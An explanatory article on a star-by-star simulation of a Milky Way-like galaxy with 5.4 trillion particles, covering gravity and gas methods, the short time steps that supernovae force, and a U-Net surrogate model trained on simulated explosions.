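# Simulating the Milky Way with 5.4 trillion particles and an AI model of supernovae

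## What was simulated and how a galaxy simulation works

In November 2026 a team led by Keiya Hirashima of RIKEN, a national research institute in Japan, and Michiko Fujii of the University of Tokyo reported a simulation of a galaxy like the Milky Way that used 5.4 trillion particles. Each particle is a point that represents a fixed mass of stars, gas or dark matter. For a galaxy of a given mass, using more particles means that each one represents less mass, so the simulation can show finer structure. With trillions of particles, the team could represent individual stars and their explosions inside a whole galaxy.

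"Architecture-Agnostic Exascale Star-by-Star Simulation of Our Galaxy" appeared at SC26, a yearly supercomputing conference held in Chicago from 15 to 20 November. According to AstroArts' *世界最高分解能の天の川銀河シミュレーションに成功*, a Japanese news report of 24 November, the team ran its code on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, both in the United States, and on the JUPITER Booster at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. All three are exascale machines, which can do at least $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second. They get most of that speed from graphics processors (GPUs), made by AMD for Frontier, Intel for Aurora and NVIDIA for JUPITER. "Architecture-agnostic" means one code runs efficiently on all three makes of GPU.

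Gough (2026), in *AI Helps Three Powerful Supercomputers Simulate The Milky Way In Extraordinary Detail*, describes the computers as linked together, which is almost certainly a misreading. The processors in such a simulation have to exchange data at every step, and a transatlantic connection would be far too slow for that. AstroArts reports high efficiency on each machine and does not mention a combined run.

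The team used a surrogate model for the most computationally demanding part of the simulation, the spread of gas after a star explodes. A surrogate model is a neural network trained on finished examples of a calculation to predict the end state from a new starting state without running the calculation. PHEASANT, the name Gough gives this network, is the name of the collaboration and its simulation project, which brings together people from astrophysics, deep learning and high-performance computing.

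The collaboration had announced a smaller, 300-billion-particle run a year earlier. Besides Hirashima and Fujii, the University of Tokyo's *Realizing a 300-Billion-Particle Simulation of the Milky Way with AI* (2025) lists Naoto Harada of the same university, Takayuki Saitoh and Junichiro Makino of Kobe University, and Kohji Yoshikawa of the University of Tsukuba. RIKEN and the universities of Tokyo, Kobe, Tsukuba and Hokkaido jointly announced the 2026 result on 18 November.

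The paper was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for innovation in applying supercomputers to science, engineering and data analysis. The prize went instead to ten researchers from Chinese institutions on 19 November, as 赵 (2026) reported in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*. Swayne (2026), in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, describes their work as an exascale quantum chemistry calculation that modelled the electrons of the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a part of the enzyme that converts nitrogen into ammonia. Because the prize is for innovation in computing, the paper's selection as a finalist reflects the design and speed of the galaxy code more than the astronomy.

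### The parts of the Milky Way

The Milky Way is a disk galaxy, with a thin rotating disk of stars and gas inside a much larger halo of dark matter. Dark matter gives off no light, so astronomers infer its presence from its gravity. The Sun is one of more than 100 billion stars in the galaxy.

The model galaxy in *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (Hirashima, Harada and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the 300-billion-particle run, contains $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ solar masses of dark matter, $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ of stars and $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ of gas. Dark matter is thus about 94 percent of the mass and gas only about 1 percent, although the gas causes most of the computational difficulty.

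The halo extends to about 200,000 parsecs (a parsec is $3 \times 10^{16}$ metres, or 3.26 light-years). The shell of gas that an exploding star drives outward is a few parsecs across. Gas temperatures range from about 10 kelvin in the clouds where stars form to about 10 million kelvin around explosions. A simulation of the whole galaxy has to cover these full ranges of size and temperature at once.

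A galaxy simulation can start from an already formed galaxy instead of the Big Bang. Hirashima and colleagues start with a disk galaxy built with a modified version of the modelling program AGAMA. They adjusted its parameters to reproduce the Milky Way. Near the centre, the halo's density is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. The disk's surface density rises exponentially toward the centre, and its thickness is about a tenth of its characteristic radius. The galaxy resembles the Milky Way in mass and shape, but its star particles do not correspond to particular stars such as the Sun.

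### What a particle stands for

The mass that one particle represents is the simulation's mass resolution, and a smaller mass means finer detail. For the largest run of 2025 the figures were:

| Component | Total mass (solar masses) | Mass of one particle (solar masses) | Number of particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 6.0 | $1.8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Stars | $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.75 | $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ |
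| Gas | $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.75 | $4.9 \times 10^{10}$ |

For dark matter and stars, the total mass divided by the particle mass gives the number of particles. The figures in the gas row don't match, because 49 billion particles of 0.75 solar masses make about 37 billion solar masses, three times the stated total. The particle count may include thin gas in the halo, which the model also contains.

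Dark matter accounts for 60 percent of the particles, even though each of its particles is eight times as heavy as the others. The team can use heavier particles for dark matter because it only supplies gravity and does not cool, form stars or explode. If the galaxy simulated in 2026 has the same total mass as the one simulated in 2025, increasing the number of particles from 300 billion to 5.4 trillion lowers the average mass per particle from about 4 solar masses to about 0.2.

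In a star-by-star simulation, each star particle has about the mass of a single star, but it does not necessarily represent an individual star. Real stars range from less than a tenth of the Sun's mass to more than a hundred times it, whereas the 72 billion star particles in the 2025 simulation's starting disk all had the same mass. Gough reasonably calls such a particle a proxy for the population of stars. The term "star-by-star" applies more literally to stars that form during the run, because the code can make a single massive star explode at its own place and time.

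### Computing gravity

Every particle attracts every other. Hirashima and colleagues give the force on particle $i$ from particle $j$ as

$$\mathbf{F}_{ij} = -\frac{G\,m_i m_j}{s_{ij}^3}\,\mathbf{r}_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sqrt{\epsilon_i^2 + \epsilon_j^2 + r_{ij}^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the masses, $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is the vector from $j$ to $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is its length. The two $\epsilon$ terms make the distance $s_{ij}$ longer than the true distance $r_{ij}$; without them the formula is Newton's law. The $\epsilon$ terms are softening lengths, and they matter only when two particles come close together. Newton's force grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so two point masses that nearly collide would fling each other away. That would be wrong for a dark matter particle, which stands for six solar masses of something spread thinly through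 space. With softening, the force levels off at short range and drops to zero when the particles coincide. The right softening length depends on the particle's mass and on whether it represents dark matter, gas or stars.

The formula is simple, but it applies to every pair of particles, and 5.4 trillion particles form about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ pairs. Even if each pair took a single arithmetic operation (it takes many more), a machine doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need more than five months to advance the galaxy by one step.

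The team therefore uses a tree code, a method that Josh Barnes and Piet Hut introduced in 1986. The code encloses the galaxy in a cube, divides the cube into eight smaller ones, and keeps dividing until each cell holds only a few particles. To calculate the pull on a particle, it adds up the pulls of nearby particles one by one but treats each distant cell as a single mass at the cell's centre of gravity. The work then grows as $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of particles. The approximation introduces a small error in the pull of distant matter, which users control by choosing how far away a cell must be, relative to its width, before it counts as one mass.

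### Computing the gas

Stars and dark matter particles respond to gravity alone. Gas also has pressure, and pressure depends on density, which a set of separate points does not have. Smoothed-particle hydrodynamics (SPH) supplies the density by averaging over neighbouring gas particles. In its textbook form the density at particle $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \sum_j m_j\, W(r_{ij}, h_i)$$

The function $W$, called the kernel, gives the most weight to the nearest neighbours and none to particles beyond a radius set by the kernel size $h_i$. The code calculates the pressure from the density and temperature, and differences in pressure push the gas from crowded regions toward emptier ones.

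Hirashima and colleagues say a kernel typically contains about 100 gas particles, so it is small in a dense cloud and large in thin gas. The right size isn't known in advance, so the code starts with an estimate, counts the neighbours and corrects the estimate. With a good first estimate, two rounds are usually enough.

If every gas property is an average over about 100 particles, a simulation with gas particles of 0.75 solar masses blurs the gas over about 75 solar masses. It can follow a cloud of thousands of solar masses well, but it cannot resolve a clump with the mass of the Sun, even though each particle is lighter than that.

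Galaxy simulations can also use methods other than SPH. GIZMO, a code that other groups use for galaxies, has a newer mesh-free method that Hirashima and colleagues themselves describe as more accurate than SPH. Another code, AREPO, divides space into cells whose shapes change as the gas moves. The advantage of SPH is its simplicity. It represents gas as particles, just like stars and dark matter, and each particle keeps its mass, so numerical errors in the flow cannot create or destroy gas.

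### One step of the simulation

The calculation advances in time steps, each covering a stretch of simulated time $\Delta t$. Hirashima and colleagues use the leapfrog scheme, in which velocities and positions take turns. In an ordinary simulation without a surrogate model, one step goes like this:

1. Change each particle's velocity by half a step, using the forces already known: $\mathbf{v} \leftarrow \mathbf{v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}\,\Delta t$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration.
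2. Move each particle with that velocity for the full step: $\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}\,\Delta t$.
3. Compute gravity and gas forces again at the new positions.
4. Change the velocities by the remaining half step, using the new forces.
5. Turn cold, dense gas into new stars, add the energy of stars that explode, and heat or cool the rest of the gas.
6. Recompute kernel sizes and gas forces, because the previous item has changed the temperatures.
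7. Choose the length of the next step.

Splitting the velocity change in two makes the scheme accurate to second order, so halving $\Delta t$ cuts the accumulated error to about a quarter. Moving every particle and then updating its velocity would only halve the error. The symmetry of the split also keeps orbits from slowly gaining or losing energy when the step length is constant, which matters over a long run. The 2025 simulation used a 2,000-year step, in which the Sun would travel about half a parsec. At that step length, a billion years of galactic history takes 500,000 steps.

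A galaxy simulation has to model heating and cooling as well as forces, because forces alone would never produce stars. Gas falling toward the disk is warm, and its pressure resists further collapse. The gas loses energy by radiation, settles into the disk and in places cools to about 10 kelvin, cold enough for gravity to overcome the pressure and pull it together into stars.

### Why individual stars matter

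The Big Bang left hydrogen and helium, and stars made most of the other elements. When massive stars explode as supernovae, they scatter carbon, oxygen, magnesium and iron into the surrounding gas, from which later stars and planets form. Some of the gas leaves the disk and eventually falls back. This cycle has gone on for about 10 billion years, and tracing it is much of the reason for building such a simulation. In a statement that RIKEN (2025) published with the earlier run, Hirashima spoke of learning "how the elements that formed life itself emerged within our galaxy".

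Stars of more than about ten solar masses drive the cycle, although they are at most a few percent of all stars. Their radiation heats the surrounding gas, and each typically releases $10^{51}$ erg when it explodes, roughly as much as the Sun will radiate in its whole life of ten billion years. These stars die young, so they tend to explode near the clouds in which they formed, where the blast can break up a cloud or stir turbulence in it. Supernova feedback is the energy, momentum and heavy elements that exploding stars give to the gas. Its effect depends on where each explosion happens and how dense the gas is there.

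Coarse particles lose this information. Hirashima's group presented *大規模並列計算とAIで実現する Star-by-star銀河シミュレーションの高速化* (平島, 森脇 and colleagues, 2025) at the spring 2025 meeting of the Astronomical Society of Japan. They wrote that modelling supernovae properly requires a resolution of about one solar mass, while conventional codes stay near 1,000 solar masses. A star particle of 1,000 solar masses represents a group of stars, of which perhaps ten will explode.

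Large particle masses are a worse problem for the gas than for the stars. Suppose the code adds the $10^{51}$ erg of one supernova as heat to the 100 nearest gas particles. If each particle has one solar mass, the gas reaches roughly 20 million kelvin, about as hot as in real supernovae, and its pressure drives a shell outward. If each has 1,000 solar masses, the same energy warms the gas to only about 20,000 kelvin. Gas at that temperature radiates its heat away quickly, so the explosion dies out before it pushes any gas outward.

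Modellers using coarse particles get around this with a sub-grid model, a formula that adds the average effect of supernovae. Such formulas can give a galaxy a realistic rate of star formation, but the modeller sets the strength of the feedback, so the simulation is poor evidence of how strong it is. With particles of about one solar mass, the blast can develop from the gas physics itself, although following it directly requires very short time steps while the gas is hot.

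## Finding what slows the simulation: the time step after a supernova

Running more, lighter particles on a bigger computer makes a simulation finer, but this soon stops working for gas. Lighter gas particles also need shorter time steps, and a bigger computer doesn't reduce the number of steps. Fujii, in a statement quoted by Gough, says that looking at smaller regions brings in denser, rapidly changing gas, which forces the simulation to take much shorter steps. The gas around a recent supernova needs the shortest steps.

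The limit comes from the Courant condition, which Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published in 1928. Pressure changes travel through gas at the speed of sound, but in one time step the code lets a gas particle respond only to its neighbours. If a sound wave could cross more than one gas element during the step, real pressure changes would outrun the calculation. Small errors would then grow with every step until the densities and temperatures meant nothing. To prevent this, the time step has to satisfy

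$$\Delta t \le C\,\frac{h}{c_s}$$

where $h$ is the size of the gas element, $c_s$ is the speed of sound in it and $C$ is a safety factor below 1. If all particles share one time step, the hottest and most compact element sets it for the whole galaxy.

In a cold cloud at 10 kelvin, the speed of sound is about 0.2 km/s, so a wave takes about five million years to cross one parsec. For gas around a supernova, Hirashima and colleagues use 1,000 km/s, which reduces the crossing time to about a thousand years. A single explosion can therefore cut the permitted time step by a factor of several thousand.

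### How the step depends on particle mass

A particle of mass $m$ in gas of density $\rho$ occupies a volume $m/\rho$, so its size is

$$h \propto \left(\frac{m}{\rho}\right)^{1/3}$$

At a fixed density, making the particles 1,000 times lighter makes each element ten times narrower. If the temperature stayed the same, the time step would become ten times shorter.

After a supernova the temperature doesn't stay the same. The code spreads a fixed energy $E$ over a fixed number of neighbouring particles $N_{\rm nb}$, so the energy per unit mass is $E/(N_{\rm nb}m)$, and lighter particles get hotter. The speed of sound grows as the square root of that energy:

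$$c_s \propto \left(\frac{E}{N_{\rm nb}\,m}\right)^{1/2} \propto m^{-1/2}$$

Dividing the size by the speed gives

$$\Delta t \propto \frac{m^{1/3}}{m^{-1/2}} = m^{5/6}$$

which is the result Hirashima and colleagues quote. (Their intermediate expression, $\rho/m^{1/3}$, looks like a misprint, since it would give lighter particles a longer step.)

In gas with about 40 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, a particle of one solar mass represents a cube of gas about one parsec wide. Sound travelling at 1,000 km/s crosses this cube in about 1,000 years. *Star-by-star simulations of the Milky Way accelerated by AI surrogate modeling* (Hirashima, 2026) sets the typical time step at a tenth of the crossing time, or 100 years. Simulating a billion years then takes ten million steps.

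The table extends this example to other masses using the $m^{5/6}$ rule. The last column is the number of particles times the number of steps, assuming all particles share the shortest step.

| Mass of one gas particle (solar masses) | Time step (years) | Steps in a billion years | Relative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 220,000 | 68 |
| 10 | 680 | 1.5 million | 4,600 |
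| 1 | 100 | 10 million | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 68 million | 22 million |

Going from 1,000 solar masses to one solar mass takes 1,000 times as many particles but about 320,000 times as much work.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The $m^{5/6}$ rule describes the moment when the code adds the energy. It can't keep holding as particles get smaller and smaller, because the temperature of a real explosion doesn't depend on the simulation's resolution. In his slides, Hirashima uses a milder rule for a galaxy of given mass, in which the number of steps grows as $N^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of particles. This rule accounts only for the shrinking size of the elements. When the particle mass falls from 1,000 solar masses to one, the number of steps grows by a factor of 10 under this rule and 316 under the steeper one.

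Hirashima and colleagues also measured the time step directly. They ran their own code without the neural network, letting the Courant condition set the step, and after a supernova the step shrank to 200 years. They expect even shorter steps later in such a run, once the galaxy has developed more structure.

The steps must run one after another, because each starts from the positions and velocities that the previous one produced. Supercomputers have become faster mainly by adding processors, which can divide the work within a step but can't run several steps at once. Ten seconds is an optimistic time for updating hundreds of billions of particles, but even at that speed, ten million steps would take more than three years. Some teams do accept run times like that. *New simulation projects what the Milky Way looked like at ‘cosmic dawn’* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the MEGATRON simulations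 of the early Milky Way, which also include radiation and chemistry, took three years.

### Why gravity alone is easier

Stars and dark matter have no pressure, so no sound wave passes through them and the Courant condition does not apply. Gravity codes commonly limit the step to a fraction of $\sqrt{\epsilon/a}$, where $\epsilon$ is the softening length and $a$ the acceleration. For a star on the Sun's orbit and a softening length of one parsec, the square root is about 400,000 years. Simulations with lighter particles usually use a shorter softening length, so the step still shrinks somewhat. However, lighter particles do not move faster, because the mass of the whole galaxy sets their orbital speeds.

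Gravity-only simulations have therefore been far larger. Hirashima and colleagues cite a 2014 run by Bédorf and colleagues that modelled the dark matter and stars of a Milky Way-sized galaxy with about 100 billion particles. The simulations of isolated disk galaxies with gas that Hirashima and colleagues list each stayed below one billion particles for another decade. Cosmological simulations, which cover large parts of the universe, have used even more particles than Bédorf's run. 刘霞 (2026) reported in *“极光”超算完成两次规模最大宇宙学模拟* that scientists at Argonne used Aurora to follow 13.4 trillion dark matter particles in each of two runs, and that the simulations and most of the analysis took about four days.

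Simulations with trillions of particles can include gas. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* describes one run on Frontier with four trillion. But it covered a volume comparable to that of a large sky survey, so each particle represented vastly more than the mass of a star, and the code did not have to follow individual supernova shells. The difficulty is simulating a large galaxy with both gas and particles of about the mass of a star.

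### Giving each particle its own time step

Only a small part of the gas is near a recent supernova, so it seems wasteful to advance the whole galaxy in the 100-year steps that this gas requires. Most galaxy codes therefore use individual time steps, calculating a limit for each particle and assigning it its own step. In the hierarchical version, the permitted steps are the longest step divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on, so particles with different steps regularly reach the same point in simulated time. At the shortest steps, the code computes new forces only for the particles due for an update and extrapolates the positions of the rest.

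Giving each particle its own time step can save a great deal of arithmetic. Suppose one particle in 10,000 needs a 100-year step and all the others can take 3,200-year steps. With a shared step, the code updates every particle 32 times in 3,200 years. With individual steps, it updates nearly all of them once, and the extra updates for the particles that need short steps add less than one percent to the total.

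The code must still take all 32 steps, however, and each one includes work that takes almost the same time however many particles are due for an update. Gravity acts across the whole galaxy, so updating even one particle requires the positions of the others. The code has to extrapolate all the positions, rebuild the tree that groups distant particles, and send data between processors. Hirashima and colleagues say that this communication takes about as long as updating all the particles.

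For example, suppose that computing the forces on all particles takes ten seconds, and that extrapolation, tree building and communication take another ten. If all particles share the short step, simulating 3,200 years takes 32 × 20 = 640 seconds. With individual steps, the one full update takes 20 seconds and the other 31 steps take ten seconds each, about 330 seconds in all. The saving is less than twofold, rather than 32-fold. On a small machine, communication takes little time and most of the saving remains, which is why the method became standard.

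The particles that need short steps also tend to lie close together, so a few processors handle them while the others sit idle. Graphics processors are also inefficient during these steps, because they are fast only when they work on many particles at once.

### Where conventional codes stop speeding up

Good measurements of this come from the version of the mesh-free code GIZMO used by FIRE-2, a project that simulates galaxy formation with detailed models of stellar feedback. In *FIRE-2 Simulations* (2017), Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues simulated a galaxy of the Milky Way's mass with 150 million particles on different numbers of processor cores. This tests strong scaling, in which the total work is fixed and doubling the cores ideally halves the run time. The code's scaling stayed close to ideal up to 2,048 cores, or about 14,000 cores per billion particles. Hirashima and colleagues interpret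 the same data as showing no further speed-up beyond about 2,000 cores. In a similar run with simpler feedback, the older public code GADGET-2 stopped getting faster at 64 to 128 cores.

Hopkins and colleagues needed a good deal of tuning to get that far. For example, when they divided the galaxy among processors, they gave extra weight to dense star-forming gas and young stars, because those particles would soon need more computation. This reduced the load imbalance at the shortest steps by a factor of two to three. Much like Hirashima's group, they say the remaining problem is that a small dense region can't be split over many processors, so the processors handling the rest of the galaxy have to wait for it to catch up.

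The 2,000-core limit depends on the problem being simulated. Hopkins and colleagues also tested weak scaling, in which the amount of work grows with the number of cores. When they enlarged the simulated volume and kept the particle mass the same, the code ran efficiently on more than 250,000 cores. When they instead put more particles into the same galaxy, even the ideal run time increased, as $N^{1/3}$, because the time steps became shorter. The actual run time grew slightly faster because new dense structures, such as star clusters, appeared at the finer resolution.

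If the simulation could still use 14,000 cores per billion particles at 300 billion particles, which is a generous assumption, it could run on about four million cores. Each core would have as many particles as before, so each step would take as long as before. But there would be about 13 times as many steps by the $N^{1/3}$ rule and more than 500 times as many by the $m^{5/6}$ rule, so the finer simulation would take longer even though the number of cores had grown in proportion to the number of particles.

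Dense structures such as star clusters also cause short steps in these runs. Hopkins (2017), in *A New Public Release of the GIZMO Code*, mentions some that need steps of less than 100 years. Feedback can speed up a simulation by breaking up dense regions that would otherwise need short steps for the rest of the run. According to Hopkins and colleagues, they could not have finished their simulations at the same resolution without feedback. Removing the short steps after supernovae therefore helps most if the explosions still disperse the gas as they should.

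### Simplified supernova recipes and what they lose

The other usual remedy is to keep the particles heavy and use a sub-grid model for the supernovae. Heavy particles allow longer time steps, and so does the sub-grid model, because the code never has to heat gas to ten million kelvin.

How a supernova blast develops determines what the sub-grid model has to supply. At first, the ejected material expands almost freely. Once it has swept up more than its own mass of surrounding gas, the Sedov–Taylor phase begins. The hot gas inside loses hardly any energy as it pushes outward on the swept-up gas, whose momentum grows by up to a factor of ten. Then a thin, dense shell forms and radiates the heat away, after which the gas keeps moving with the momentum it already has.

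Smith, Sijacki and Shen (2017), in *Supernova feedback in numerical simulations of galaxy formation*, give the radius at which the dense shell forms as

$$r_{\rm SF} = 30\ \text{pc} \times \left(\frac{n}{1\ \text{cm}^{-3}}\right)^{-0.46}$$

where $n$ is the number of gas particles (atoms or molecules) per cubic centimetre, and say that a simulation needs at least three resolution elements within it. In a star-forming cloud with $n = 100$ the radius is about 3.6 parsecs, so each element can be only about one parsec wide. A cube of that size holds about 2.5 solar masses of hydrogen, close to the one-solar-mass resolution that Hirashima's group calls for.

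A simulation can keep coarse particles from radiating the energy away too early by switching off cooling in the heated gas for a while. It can also save up the energy of several supernovae and release it in one larger explosion, which keeps the average energy right but loses the time and place of each event. Many recent codes inject the final momentum directly because, as *Supernova-driven winds in simulated dwarf galaxies* (2018) explains, when the blast is unresolved, adding only heat gives the gas too little momentum and adding the energy as motion gives it too much. The code in *The Impact of Star Formation and Feedback Recipes on the Stellar Mass* (2024) adds heat where the radius at which cooling sets in spans at least four grid cells, and adds the final momentum elsewhere. In a test with one supernova in uniform gas, the momentum fell further below the expected value as the density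 rose, then slightly exceeded it when the code switched to adding momentum at about 125 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre.

Smith and colleagues compared six recipes in a small isolated galaxy of $10^{10}$ solar masses, at three resolutions. Simply adding energy failed at all but the finest resolution. Delayed cooling made the feedback so strong that it destroyed the disk. Injecting momentum worked best, with similar star formation rates at every resolution and no tuning, but it drove too little gas out of the galaxy except at the finest resolution. Observations suggest that the mass loading factor, the mass of gas driven out divided by the mass of stars formed in the same time, should be at least one. Smith and colleagues say the recipe may not be the only cause of the weak outflows, since the runs left out stellar radiation and winds.

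With momentum recipes, *How To Model Supernovae in Simulations of Star and Galaxy Formation* (2017) reports nearly identical galaxies whether or not the code also adds the leftover heat, provided that the momentum is right. Other recipes depend more on the modeller's choices. Parameters such as the supernova energy need careful calibration to reproduce observations, according to *Numerical Cosmology* (2025), which compares runs of one Milky Way-like galaxy with that parameter set to zero, $2 \times 10^{51}$ and $4 \times 10^{51}$ erg. Hopkins and colleagues point out that recipes that switch off cooling or add winds by hand cannot predict how much of the outflowing gas is hot or cold.

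Even a good momentum recipe relies on assumptions about gas the simulation can't resolve. Turbulence leaves gaps between the dense clumps in a real cloud, and the blast travels farther through the gaps, so the shell is ragged and lopsided. Smith and colleagues note that the net effect is poorly known. Hirashima and colleagues say that no analytical recipe can reproduce such complex shapes. They train their neural network on explosions in turbulent gas so that it can predict the ragged shell without the short time steps.

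## Training a network to predict what a supernova does to gas

The surrogate model takes the state of the gas in a cube around a star just before the star explodes and gives the state of the gas in the same cube 100,000 years later in one prediction. A direct calculation with 100-year steps would take about 1,000 steps. The network learns from pairs of these before and after states, which Hirashima's group had to simulate because nobody can observe a supernova remnant for 100,000 years.

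### Simulating the explosions

The fullest account of the training data is in *ASURA-FDPS-ML* (Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2024). The team simulated 400 explosions, using 300 to train the network and 100 to test it. Each simulation began with a uniform ball of gas 60 parsecs in radius, consisting of a million particles of one solar mass each. The team gave the gas random turbulent motions and let it evolve for one free-fall time, which is how long the ball would take to collapse under its own gravity if nothing resisted:

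$$t_{\rm ff} = \left(\frac{3\pi}{32\,G\rho_0}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the starting density. For this ball it comes to about eight million years. By then the gas has gathered into dense filaments with gaps between them, much as in a star-forming region. The team then added $10^{51}$ erg of heat to 100 particles at the cloud's centre of mass and followed the blast. The filaments and gaps make each shell lopsided in its own way, which is what the network has to learn.

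Gravity limits how far ahead the network can predict. Around exploding stars the gas can reach about 1,000 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, where the free-fall time is about a million years. The team chose to predict 100,000 years ahead, a tenth of that time, so that gravity barely moves the cold gas. By then the blast has also left the Sedov–Taylor phase, and its shell is coasting.

To choose the particle mass, the team simulated the same explosion with particles of 0.1, 1 and 10 solar masses. The shell's momentum, energy, speed and mass were nearly the same at 1 solar mass as at 0.1, so lighter particles would have required more computation while barely improving the accuracy of these overall values.

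Generating the training data takes little computing time compared with a galaxy simulation. *Surrogate Modeling for Computationally Expensive Simulations of Supernovae in High-Resolution Galaxy Simulations* (Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulating 100,000 years of one explosion takes several hours on one node of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. At five hours each, 400 explosions would need 2,000 node-hours, which Fugaku's roughly 150,000 nodes could supply in under a minute. Once trained, the network makes a prediction in 0.2 seconds on one node, and converting the gas to a grid and back takes a few more seconds.

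The training examples cover a narrower range of conditions than a real galaxy. Every training cloud contains one explosion of the standard energy, at its centre of mass. Real massive stars heat and push away the gas around them for millions of years before they explode, and the training simulations leave this out. They also simplify the start of the explosion by beginning with hot gas already in place, which skips the free expansion of the ejected material. Hirashima and colleagues estimate that simulating this expansion would require particles 10 to 100 times lighter than the ejected mass of a few solar masses.

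In his slides, Hirashima gives the mean density around the training explosions as about 4 to 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, but the galaxy code uses the network for any explosion in gas denser than one. Explosions at densities between one and four also fall outside the training range, where neural networks are generally less reliable.

Other researchers can check or reuse the simulations, which the team has made public in *The Well* (2024), a 15-terabyte collection of 16 sets of physics simulations for machine learning.

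### From particles to a grid

The network needs data on a regular grid, but SPH particles move with the gas and are irregularly spaced. The code therefore cuts out a cube 60 parsecs wide, centred on the explosion, and divides it into 64 cells along each side. This gives $64^3 = 262{,}144$ cells, each about 0.94 parsecs wide.

The cube has to be large enough to contain the blast. The Sedov–Taylor solution for an explosion in uniform gas gives the radius of the shell as

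$$R(t) = \xi\left(\frac{E}{\rho}\right)^{1/5} t^{2/5}$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\rho$ the density of the surrounding gas and $\xi$ a constant of about 1.15. In gas with 50 atoms per cubic centimetre, the shell would be about 15 parsecs from the star after 100,000 years. It will really be somewhat closer, because the formula ignores the energy that the gas radiates away. The faces of the cube are 30 parsecs from the star, so there is room to spare. At one atom per cubic centimetre the formula gives about 34 parsecs, and the blast may come close to the faces or even cross them.

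To fill a cell, the code averages over 64 neighbouring particles with the SPH kernel $W$:

$$A_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,A_j, \qquad w_{cj} = \frac{m_j}{\rho_j}\,W(r_{cj},h)$$

Here $A_c$ is a quantity such as temperature in cell $c$, $A_j is the same quantity for particle $j$, and $r_{cj}$ is the distance between the cell and the particle. The weights $w_{cj}$ should add up to one, but they don't quite when the particles are unevenly spaced. If every particle near a cell has a temperature of 100 kelvin and the weights add up to 0.9, the cell gets 90 kelvin. The code corrects this by dividing temperature and velocity by the sum of the weights. It doesn't correct the density, which has to preserve how the particles are spread.

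A grid lets the team use convolutional networks, which are well tested on images, and makes the network independent of the number and mass of the particles. However, any structure smaller than a cell is lost. At the average density of the training clouds, the cube holds roughly a quarter of a million particles of one solar mass, or about one per cell. In gas with 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, about 20 particles fall in each cell and the grid keeps only their average. The thin, dense shell around the hot gas loses the most detail. Hirashima and colleagues found that the predicted gas looks much like the simulated gas but more blurred, which they attribute to the size of the cells.

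### Why five quantities become eight cubes

The network works with the gas's density, temperature and three velocity components, which are enough to restart an SPH calculation. It doesn't include heavy elements, which help gas to cool, so it can only reproduce cooling at the composition of its training clouds. The composition of the Milky Way's gas varies from the centre outward. The network also doesn't predict where the new carbon or iron from the exploded star ends up.

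A supernova can change the temperature of gas by six orders of magnitude. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true values, so if the network were trained on temperature itself, the hottest cells would dominate the error. A 10 percent error at 10 million kelvin is a million kelvin, while predicting 20 kelvin for a cloud at 10 kelvin is an error of only 10 kelvin, even though it doubles the temperature. The code therefore uses the base-10 logarithm of temperature and density, so that an error of a factor of two is a difference of 0.3 at any value.

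Velocities need logarithms too, but negative components have no real logarithm, so the code splits each of the three components into two cubes. One holds the logarithm of the speed where the gas moves in the positive direction and zero elsewhere, and the other does the same for the negative direction. These six cubes, plus one each for density and temperature, make eight in total.

For example, a cell of hot gas after an explosion might have these values:

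| Quantity | Value in the cell | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre | −1.0 |
| Temperature | 10 million kelvin | 7.0 |
| Velocity along $x$ | +300 km/s | 2.48 (positive cube), 0 (negative cube) |
| Velocity along $y$ | −20 km/s | 0 (positive cube), 1.30 (negative cube) |
| Velocity along $z$ | +5 km/s | 0.70 (positive cube), 0 (negative cube) |

Splitting the velocities also suits an explosion, in which gas on opposite sides of the star moves in opposite directions. Hirashima and colleagues say that the velocities have two separate peaks and that the split improves accuracy. The encoding is slightly awkward because zero is also the logarithm of a speed of exactly one unit. The network can also predict motion in both directions in the same cell, so the code needs a rule for combining the two cubes.

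Logarithms also change which errors matter in training. An error of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of temperature makes the temperature about 26 percent too high or 21 percent too low. That hardly affects the explosion if the cell is cold, but it noticeably changes the total energy if it occurs in the few cells with most of the heat.

### How the U-Net works

The network is a three-dimensional version of U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for analysing medical images. Its basic operation is convolution, in which a layer multiplies the values in a small block around each cell by a set of weights and adds up the results. The layer uses the same weights everywhere in the cube, so once it has learned to detect a pattern in one place, such as the edge of a filament, it can detect that pattern anywhere. Training means finding good values for the weights.

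A single convolution over a block three cells wide carries information only one cell outward. A blast that travels 15 parsecs crosses about 16 cells, so a network working only at full resolution would need about 16 layers to connect the star with the gas that its shell reaches. U-Net avoids this with a downward path, which alternates convolutions with steps that shrink the grid, typically by half along each side. After three halvings, the grid has only eight cells along each side, each about 7.5 parsecs wide, so the blast crosses only two or three cells. The network can then relate the explosion to the large filaments and gaps around it.

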